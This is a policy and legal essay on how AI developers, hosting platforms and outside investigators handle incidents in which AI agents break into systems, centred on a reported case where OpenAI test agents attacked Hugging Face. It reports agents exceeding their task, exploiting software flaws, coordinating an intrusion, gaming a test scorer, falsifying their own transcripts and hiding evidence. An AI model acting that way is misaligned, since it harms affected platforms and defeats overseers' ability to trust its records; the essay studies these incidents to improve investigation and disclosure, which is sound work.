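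Developers and hosting platforms can avoid most of the risk of losing legal privilege by sharing facts but not their lawyers' analysis. The credentials, hostname and storage account that linked the July investigations were facts, so neither company gave up privilege by discussing them.

In its August report, OpenAI describes its outside experts, including CrowdStrike, as "retained to assist counsel", which suggests that it wanted to keep their work privileged. But OpenAI also says it hired CrowdStrike to validate findings and help identify improvements to technology, policies and procedures, which sounds a lot like the ordinary security work in the Clark Hill case. A court could easily decide that at least some of CrowdStrike's work is not privileged.

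OpenAI published a detailed report that included warnings it had missed, so hiring experts through lawyers need not prevent candour. But if CrowdStrike disagreed with OpenAI about something important, OpenAI could try to keep that disagreement from Hugging Face. In *The Cybersecurity Privilege* (2016), the law professor Jeff Kosseff proposed protecting cybersecurity work whether or not a lawyer directed it. Companies would then have less reason to put lawyers between investigators and the people who need their findings.

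### The 2015 information-sharing act

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify:

- a way of probing a system for weaknesses
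- a vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one or defeating a security control
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an intruder in
- a way of controlling somebody else's system remotely without permission
- the harm an incident caused, including what data an intruder took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it

The sender must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If the sender follows the Act's rules, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself. Receiving an indicator creates no duty to act on it, which should reassure a platform that gets more warnings than it can check.

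The protection for privilege is narrower. A company that gives an indicator to the federal government does not waive privilege or trade-secret protection, but the Act has no matching rule for information that one company gives another. This is a serious gap for a developer and a platform investigating together.

The Act also does not excuse a break-in. Suppose Calder AI, the developer in the invented notice, sends Northgate the network address its agents used. The Act protects Calder from liability for sending the address, but Northgate can still sue over the intrusion, and the Act does not expressly stop Northgate from using the address as evidence. The Act also limits how governments can use indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but this limit would not help Calder much if the activity was unlawful hacking.

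Companies also cannot count on the Act staying in force. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025 and lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 and then, in a stopgap funding bill, to 11 December. That was still the expiry date on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

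The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support the extension, but that the Senate's July vote to start debating its own version failed, 50 to 46. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech.

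If the Act lapses again, companies can still share information, but the ordinary rules on privacy, liability and competition will apply. The Act's protections will still cover anything shared while it was in force. For new exchanges, a company's lawyers may have to review each one from scratch, and a developer investigating an intrusion over a weekend does not have time to wait for that review.

### Whether agent transcripts qualify

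The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat fits AI agents fairly well, although Congress did not write it with them in mind. It covers any action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its information. It does not require a human attacker or a hostile motive, so the actions of an agent trying to pass a test can qualify. It is harder to determine whether a particular part of the agent's transcript counts as an indicator, and there is little case law on this.

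| Material | Likely to qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses, hostnames, the first characters of a stolen token | Yes | They help a platform recognise the intruder |
| Tool calls that show how the agent got in | Yes | They describe a method of exploitation |
| A list of files the agent copied | Yes | It describes the harm |
| Chain of thought in which the agent plans the break-in | Probably | It may reveal a method or the next target |
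| Chain of thought about the agent's reasons | Uncertain | A motive might count as another "attribute" of the threat |
| Training methods and unrelated test settings | Probably not | A platform rarely needs them to identify the threat |
| A complete transcript | Probably not as a whole | Much of it may have nothing to do with the intrusion |

The word "necessary" in the definition causes most of the difficulty. A developer can reasonably send the 20 lines in which an agent finds and uses a token, but would struggle to justify sending 2,000 lines as necessary. But investigators often need the surrounding text to understand those 20 lines or check whether the agent falsified them.

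The reason for sharing matters too. A platform that wants to know where agents might go next has a cybersecurity purpose, but a researcher who wants to know why training produced such agents may not, even though the answer could help defenders. In July, for example, other companies hosting similar tests could have judged their own risk better if they had known that the agents were interested in a test's scorer.

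A cautious developer should therefore send indicators immediately under the Act and share longer transcripts under a separate confidentiality agreement. Congress could make sharing easier by having the Act explicitly cover the records of an AI agent's behaviour that a recipient needs to investigate an intrusion. The House bill would define AI and address its use for cybersecurity, but neither change would clearly bring whole transcripts within the Act.

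### Competition law and confidentiality agreements

Competition law is usually a poor reason to refuse to share incident evidence. It is meant to stop rivals from coordinating on matters such as prices and output, and sharing a list of stolen credentials does not help them do that. The US Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The 2015 Act also exempts both sharing threat indicators and helping to investigate a threat, so the exemption may cover joint work on a transcript even if the whole transcript is not an indicator.

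The exemption doesn't cover everything companies might discuss after an incident. Two developers can tell each other that a contractor's test environment is faulty, but agreeing to boycott the contractor would carry a real legal risk. Each should also decide on its own whether to delay its next model. They can lower the risk by leaving sales and product managers out of the conversation and keeping a record of what it was about.

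Confidentiality agreements are a more serious obstacle. A testing contractor may have promised each developer not to reveal anything about that developer's models. A platform may have promised its customers not to share their records. The 2015 Act expressly leaves contracts between companies in force, so it does not free contractors or platforms from these promises.

The companies can write an exception to confidentiality into their contract before an incident happens. Calder's agreement with a testing contractor might read: "Either party may give an affected organisation the technical facts it needs to identify and stop unauthorised access, and will tell the other party within 24 hours." Without such a clause, the contractor may need its client's permission to report the client's own incident.

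### Trade secrets in transcripts

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Parts of an agent's transcript may well qualify, because they can show what tasks a developer uses, what tools it gives its models and how its newest model solves problems. A competitor might also train its own model on the chain of thought, which is one reason developers restrict how much of it outsiders can quote.

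A trade secret usually keeps its legal protection when it is shared under a confidentiality agreement, but loses it when it is published. Delangue's request is therefore difficult for OpenAI, because he wanted every researcher to see the traces, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. Jacobs notes that publishing them would probably expose details of how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened. OpenAI could have given them to Hugging Face privately at much less risk.

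The strength of the claim depends on the passage. A developer has a good reason to hide a training technique that took years to develop. It has a poor reason to hide the fact that its agent copied a file from somebody else's server, because the server's owner can usually discover that anyway. (Publishing the exact commands could still help attackers, but that is a security concern, not a trade secret.)

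Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's trade secret claims, because the developer has removed the evidence they would need. It may be tempted to call an embarrassing passage a trade secret. An independent reviewer could read the full version and state publicly what kinds of information the developer removed and whether the removals change the account of what happened. In a lawsuit, a judge can similarly order the company to show the material only to the other side's lawyers and experts.

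### Commercial dependence

A company may keep quiet even when it has a strong legal case, because it needs the other company's business. Hugging Face had already shown in July that it could investigate without OpenAI's models, so it was less exposed to this pressure than many platforms.

If Hugging Face still has a claim against OpenAI over the July intrusion, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives Nvidia a large say in whether to pursue it. Nvidia has reasons not to damage OpenAI, because it has invested in the company and sells it the chips it needs. If Nvidia expects to sell OpenAI many more chips, it might reasonably decide that the claim is not worth the trouble.

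The purchase could also make Hugging Face more candid. Nvidia is much less likely than an independent platform to fear losing access to OpenAI's models. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance includes Hugging Face but not OpenAI, according to Jacobs, so Nvidia also has some commercial interest in showing that closed developers make mistakes. Hugging Face published its technical timeline before Nvidia announced the purchase, so the timeline isn't evidence of how candid the platform will be under its new owner.

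OpenAI may also now have more reason to hesitate to share transcripts, because Hugging Face's staff will work for a company that develops its own AI models, and people there outside the security team could take an interest in them. The companies can limit access to named investigators and forbid the use of the transcripts to train models. They should also ensure that any settlement lets both sides warn affected parties and answer investigators' questions, because a platform that accepts money or computing power in return for silence may leave its own customers uninformed.

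### A safe harbour for prompt disclosure

Congress could offer developers a safe harbour, a rule that reduces their legal risk if they disclose an incident quickly. Affected organisations would hear sooner and could revoke stolen credentials before someone else used them. Developers would also spend less time getting lawyers to approve what they disclose. Google said nothing publicly about its models' break-ins until a newspaper asked, which suggests that voluntary disclosure is not always enough, though it is not known whether fear of lawsuits was the reason.

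US aviation has a limited safe harbour of this kind. A pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Regulators learn about mistakes they would otherwise miss.

A safe harbour for prompt disclosure could also protect negligent companies. OpenAI announced its role in the July intrusion a day after finding the link, so it would have met almost any deadline. If that had protected it from liability for the intrusion itself, weeks of missed warnings would have been excused, and Hugging Face would have had to pay for its own clean-up, however careless OpenAI had been.

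A deadline that starts at discovery could also reward developers for not looking, because a company that never searched its old test runs would have no deadline to miss. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did search, but then took about four weeks to notify Services Australia. Under a three-day deadline, that delay would have denied it protection.

It makes more sense to legally protect the disclosure of an incident than the conduct it reveals. Courts could bar plaintiffs from using a promptly sent notice as evidence but still let them obtain the original logs and transcripts, much as a 2022 US law does for certain mandatory incident reports. Regulators could reduce penalties for developers that notify quickly and regularly search their records. Affected parties should keep their right to compensation, and developers that hid evidence or acted recklessly should get no protection.

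This narrower safe harbour would leave developers with some legal risk. Plaintiffs would still argue that a developer had been reckless, as LASST and Bonta more or less do already, and a court might take years to decide. But a developer could tell a platform that its agents had broken in without worrying that the warning would become the main evidence against it.

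## Terms for independent investigators

Even with a safe harbour, the public would have to rely on the developer's and the platform's accounts of an incident. Outside investigators can check those accounts, but how much they can establish depends on who appoints and pays them, what they may ask and see, who has final say over their report, and whether the affected platform takes part. METR and Redwood's review of the July intrusion is a useful example because the investigators published most of these terms.

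### Appointment and payment

OpenAI chose the investigators and agreed the terms with them on 29 July, eight days after announcing that its agents were responsible. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records, and valued that use at roughly $400,000.

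These credits were a working tool, not income, so they probably did little to bias the investigators, but they did give OpenAI control over the pace of the work. OpenAI let the investigators process 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. Wijk and colleagues found the increases very helpful, but a less willing developer could have slowed the work by keeping the first limit, without refusing anything.

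### Seven questions and eighteen days

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' behaviour in training since May and their takeover of more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

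Within those dates, the investigators agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble those METR had published a day earlier in a proposal for investigating incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is fair, though the answer could shift some blame onto the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot solve 30–40% of its tasks in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents given impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. But OpenAI chose the test and launched tens of thousands of agents on it at once.

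The agreement excluded three of METR's own questions: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the agents. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were. The review can therefore explain what the agents thought they were doing, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner or has fixed the problem. Hugging Face and its users probably cared more about the questions OpenAI left out.

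### Three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July and started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts, then the full set of 1.2 million entries late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

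On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of records, but offered to go ahead without it if OpenAI wanted to move faster. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that the full set would take substantially longer to put together, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August. On that visit, the investigators tested how complete their records were by sampling 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three to the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

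OpenAI then invited them back for 15 and 16 August and supplied a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. Cotra told The New York Times that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that only on the last day had it understood the complex way the agents organised themselves.

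OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, which its agreement did not require. If it had kept to the original two days, the public report would probably have been based on less than a third of the evidence. An agreement should therefore include a completeness test like this one and give the investigators more time and records if the test fails. The developer can repeat the test itself, as OpenAI did, so the two sides have less to argue about.

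Other limits on access remained to the end. The investigators could read the records only in OpenAI's offices, and could not search its systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had sealed. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers there. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced Artifactory, and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical step from the ten days before that date.

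### Control of the text

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. This statement is a valuable safeguard because readers cannot judge the importance of information they cannot see. OpenAI's cuts included details of how it had trained the main model and how large the agents' budgets were.

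OpenAI also limited how much the investigators could quote from the agents' chains of thought. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They left out one passage about how an agent might use a falsified result because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. A limit on excerpts therefore does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because readers most need the original words then.

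The company also gave feedback on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone through several drafts. Such comments can improve a report, but they let a developer soften it without removing any facts. The investigators could publish the developer's written comments alongside the report so readers could judge their effect.

OpenAI's technical report drew partly on METR's findings, so agreement between the two organizations' reports may not be independent confirmation. The independent investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

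### What the review added

The review showed that the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were among about 1,200 using the message board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

It also showed that the agents had little to gain. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the codes that the test accepted as proof of success. They held the codes back because they believed a second check of their transcripts would disqualify them. Much of the campaign against Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how to get past this second check, which OpenAI had never set up.

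Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. No one could have learned any of this from either company's access logs.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents in the attack stopped running at once, including the main coordinators. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, when activity had already dropped sharply. The investigators think an outside process probably killed the runs, but they do not know why. If OpenAI's systems stopped the agents by chance, Hugging Face's containment is weaker evidence that a platform can stop a swarm of this size. An investigator with access to OpenAI's infrastructure records might have found out why the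 runs stopped.

### Hugging Face's absence

Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the intrusion. They mention interviewing OpenAI's researchers but not Hugging Face's staff. This gap is serious because Hugging Face's server logs could have supplied exact times for many actions and an outside check on the falsified transcripts.

Hugging Face could also have contributed questions, such as whether copies of its data remained on other services or how much of the attack its own defences had stopped.

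An outside investigator can also help when two companies do not want to share all their records with each other. OpenAI could let the investigator read transcripts that it considers trade secrets, and Hugging Face could provide logs containing customer data. The investigator would compare them and tell both companies the result. Neither company's lawyers would have to approve giving its full records to a possible opponent in a lawsuit, although a court might still order the investigator to produce them.

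### Criticism of the terms

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to a single week. The formal period was 18 days, but the newspaper is right about nearly all of the evidence. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

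Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood and is therefore unlikely to be biased against the investigators, told the newspaper that they had covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected secrecy as an excuse for denying outsiders access. She said that nuclear and aircraft companies also protect their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to their systems.

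Other critics objected to calling the review independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite METR again. Some thought METR should have withdrawn once it saw that agents had been cooperating before the period covered by its transcripts. In their view, staying lent credibility to OpenAI's account.

METR says that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and that punishing a company for letting them investigate may discourage other companies from doing the same. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI's spokesperson called it an important precedent and promised to improve how the company supports future investigations.

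The critics are right that "outside review on the developer's terms" would have been a more accurate label. But withdrawing would probably have left the public worse off, because nobody else could count the agents or read their reasoning, and METR published the list of exclusions that its critics now cite. That defence of accepting narrow terms gets weaker each time a developer offers similar ones. Investigators accepted them in July partly because there was no precedent, but they can now ask on the first day for the kind of records provided on the third visit.

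### METR's proposal

According to The Decoder, METR proposed on 28 July that developers log every incident in which their agents misbehave and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would first establish what the agents did and why, then look for the root cause. They would ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause or only this example of it.

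METR suggests access to the models and training data, as well as ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the model's behaviour changes. These tests would be the most convincing experiments, but a developer would have to repeat some training, which can be very expensive.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and accepts that a narrower one could come first. The August review was roughly that first stage, and it ended with the root cause unresolved.

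The proposal followed METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. Some agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide evidence. The incidents involved agents that developers were using internally, so the total does not measure how many platforms were harmed.

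With 44 incidents, developers would need a threshold for which ones to refer to independent investigators. Investigating all of them at $400,000 each would cost about $18 million in computing, which these four companies could easily afford, and most cases would involve far less material than July's. Finding enough experienced investigators would be harder. But if the developer alone decides which cases are serious, it can withhold the most embarrassing ones.

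### Air-accident investigation

In aviation, the country where an accident happens must open an investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts these investigations. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the officials who regulate aviation. The NTSB can enter accident sites, examine wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas.

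The NTSB still depends on the companies' knowledge. It lets the airline, the manufacturer and others join as "parties" and send technical experts to help gather the facts. Parties cannot send lawyers or insurers, and they do not write the analysis. A party that disagrees can submit its own proposed findings, which the NTSB makes public. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists non-public details about the NTSB's investigation of a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft. The NTSB then ended Boeing's access to the information the investigation was producing. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI controlled the access that METR had to worry about losing.

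The NTSB's handling of cockpit recordings is a good model for handling chains of thought. US law forbids the NTSB to release the audio, but it publishes the parts of the written transcript that are relevant to the accident. The investigator decides what is relevant, so an arbitrary limit of thirty excerpts is unnecessary. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to help, but plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts.

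The comparison with aviation has limits. People usually notice when an aircraft crashes, but an AI incident may stay hidden for months. The law requires airliners to carry standard recorders, while each AI developer decides what its transcripts record. NTSB investigations often take more than a year, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. Annex 13 partly addresses this delay by requiring a preliminary report within 30 days, a deadline that would also suit AI incidents.

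### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the US Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and industry. The board could choose its own questions and write its own conclusions, but it had no power to demand evidence. In 2023 the department asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

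The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined an intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

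The board had two advantages over METR in this case. It spoke to affected organisations as well as Microsoft, including the State Department, which had discovered the intrusion in its own logs. It could also check Microsoft's published account. Microsoft had written in September 2023 that the hackers had probably taken the key from a record of a system crash, but later found no evidence for this. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate and corrected it the following March, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. An investigation that could not examine Microsoft's own report would have missed this.

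The Microsoft case shows that a board without subpoena power can produce a harsh report when the company cooperates voluntarily. But Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because the government was a major customer and one of the victims. A developer that has harmed a small platform would feel much less pressure to do so.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. Later that year, several Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board, but no successor appears to have published a review. The NTSB is harder to abolish because Congress created it by law.

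| | METR and Redwood | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The developer | The government or the board | The NTSB, as the law requires |
| Power to demand evidence | None | None | Subpoenas and access to the site |
| Who sets the scope | The developer, by agreement | The board | The NTSB |
| Who controls the text | The investigators, but the developer can remove non-public information | The board | The NTSB |
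| Organisations affected | No interviews described | Interviewed | Can join if they have useful technical knowledge |

### Investigators already inside

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". In July, investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face. Evaluators already working there, with passes, equipment and contacts, could have started the same day and might have asked to test the main model before OpenAI sealed it.

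OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the programme to its earlier work with outside evaluators, including the Hugging Face investigation. But the assignments mainly concern training, safety tests and monitoring. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

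Apollo's assignment comes closest to incident work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether models have tried to undermine their developer's controls during internal use. The terms also improve on August's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

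Apollo has less freedom to publish what OpenAI employees tell it. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These limits protect OpenAI from rumours, but after an incident they could also delay an important warning from an employee.

The outside assessors have less access than an OpenAI employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors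 can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Slack messages would matter a great deal in an incident investigation. For instance, the messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June could show what they knew when they let the ExploitGym run continue, which the agents' transcripts cannot show.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) thezvi is more positive and considers the four assessors credible, but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

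Embedded evaluators would also have a conflict of interest if they had approved a safeguard that later failed. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts and cooling-off periods, but a developer should go further and have a different organisation lead the incident investigation. The evaluators can help the investigators find records and understand the systems, much as a manufacturer's engineers help the NTSB.

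### An agreement made in advance

A developer and a platform can copy some of aviation's rules by contract, without waiting for Congress. Calder AI and Northgate Datasets, the invented companies from the earlier notice, might agree to this:

> Either company may call for an outside investigation if Calder's agents enter Northgate's systems without permission. The companies will choose the investigator together from a list they agreed on today. Calder will pay the full budget into a separate account before work starts. The investigator may question staff at both companies and follow the agents' activity beyond the dates initially set. Either company may ask the investigator to remove personal data, working credentials, unfixed flaws and specific trade secrets, but may not ask it to remove a finding. The investigator will decide disputed removals and publish a first report within 30 days. Either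 company may attach a reply.

Calder would pay for the investigation because its agents caused the harm and Northgate might not be able to afford it. Calder would pay in advance so that it couldn't withdraw the money if it disliked the early findings.

Many developers would refuse to let an outside investigator decide what counts as a trade secret, but a retired judge or another specialist whom both companies trust could decide instead. Small platforms have little power to negotiate even this, and the contract would not help an organisation like Services Australia, which had no agreement with the developer before the developer's agent arrived. In both cases, only a public body with legal powers could guarantee an investigation that the developer did not design.

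## Disclosing to software vendors and the public

A full investigation can take months, but some people need part of its findings much sooner. Other companies running the same faulty software need a fix, and the platform's users need to know whether to change their passwords. The developer has to get flaws repaired without alerting attackers and publish an account of the incident while it is still investigating.

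### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, who reproduces it to confirm it. The vendor then writes and tests a fix, and releases it with an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and what to install. The finder publishes the technical details last, often weeks later, to give customers time to update. Each flaw normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously.

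The finder usually sets a deadline for fixing the flaw, because without one the vendor may never fix it. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, and holds back the details for another 30 if the vendor fixes the flaw in time. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the team allows only seven days, because a warning then protects customers better than secrecy. In July 2025 the team began a trial of announcing, within a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline falls, without describing the flaw.

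OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy with no default deadline for publishing vulnerabilities. The company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, so it wanted to give maintainers time to fix them. It kept the right to publish if the public interest required it. The policy is considerate towards a volunteer who receives 50 reports in a week, but it is a poor default for a flaw that OpenAI's own agents have already used to break into a system.

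### Two older cases

In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Attackers could use the flaw to send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. Most domain name software had the same flaw, so if one vendor had released a fix before the others, attackers could have studied it and attacked the other vendors' customers.

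Sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March and agreed on a repair. The main vendors released it together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it in August, but one guessed it, and a security firm accidentally confirmed the guess on 21 July. By then, customers had had 13 days to update. The flaw had stayed secret when secrecy mattered most, partly because the group was small and partly because the repair did not show exactly what was wrong.

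The companies handling Meltdown and Spectre did worse. These were flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's private data. Project Zero reported the first of them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But programmers had to change Linux, an operating system developed in public, and outsiders noticed the unusual changes. The Register, a technology news site, broke the story a week early.

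Large cloud companies had been preparing for months, while many smaller ones learned about the flaws from the news. CERT/CC also learned about them from the news. It first advised people to replace their processors, then advised them to install updates instead. Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the US government's cyber response team in advance because it knew of no attacks using the flaws.

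In 2020, FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, revised its guidelines for flaws that affect several vendors. It advises the people involved to work out early who else needs to know, keep everyone to one timetable, consider using a coordinator, and prepare for a leak. The processor case suggests that companies whose products are at fault should also not decide alone who gets a warning, because they will naturally think of their biggest customers first.

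### OpenAI and JFrog

The Artifactory flaws should have been easier to handle, because only JFrog had to write a fix. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI reported them "responsibly and immediately", and the report of 6 July came a day after responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. But the agents had been exploiting Artifactory since 26 June, and JFrog lost those ten days because OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing.

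After that flaw was repaired, the agents used a separate, previously unknown flaw to get back onto the internet on 8 July and exploited others on 9 and 13 July, according to OpenAI. By 28 July, OpenAI had reported the flaw that gave the agents internet access, along with others that its models found during the review. Staff at OpenAI and JFrog reproduced the problems together and checked that JFrog's patches worked. Joint testing was especially useful because OpenAI had the records of how the agents combined several weaknesses. JFrog might otherwise have fixed one weakness and left another way through.

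On 21 July, OpenAI was still working with JFrog, the vendor, on a patch. Six days later, JFrog announced that it had released a fix for all customers. It had already protected its cloud customers, and it told customers running their own copies to upgrade. OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated database entry from a month later, reports nine flaws, while Willison (2026) counted eight in the release notes. The release notes are the better source, although OpenAI could have reported another flaw in the meantime.

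Three weeks from first report to general fix is quick compared with a 45-day or 90-day deadline, but slow if exploitation by OpenAI's agents counts as active exploitation, which it probably should. JFrog treated the flaw as not publicly known, and there is no sign that criminals were using it. But until 20 July, the agents' account at Organization 1 contained publicly accessible attack files that anyone could have found and learned from, including some made for use against Artifactory.

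In the second week of July, JFrog could have sent its customers a short warning that a serious fix was coming, with advice on restricting access until then. This would have given attackers a hint, but so did OpenAI's statement of 21 July, which described the product as third-party software that stores and passes on packages. Only a few widely used products fit that description. For the next six days, attackers could make a fair guess at which product was vulnerable, while many customers did not know that OpenAI's statement applied to them.

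JFrog was also too generous to both companies in its 5 August update, where it claimed that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". OpenAI may well have fixed or blocked every flaw it knew about by 7 July, but agents exploited a new one the next day. JFrog also did not say when other customers could first install the same protection.

The blog post told those customers to upgrade, but not to search their records for signs that someone had already exploited the flaws. Upgrading does not remove an intruder who is already inside. When a developer's agents have exploited a flaw, the vendor's advisory should say so plainly and include any indicators of compromise that the developer can supply.

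### When the fault is in the model's behaviour

JFrog's programmers could repair Artifactory by finding the faulty code and rewriting it, but the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face developed in training and wasn't written by anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces that behaviour to four patterns: the agents cheated to get a better score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals.

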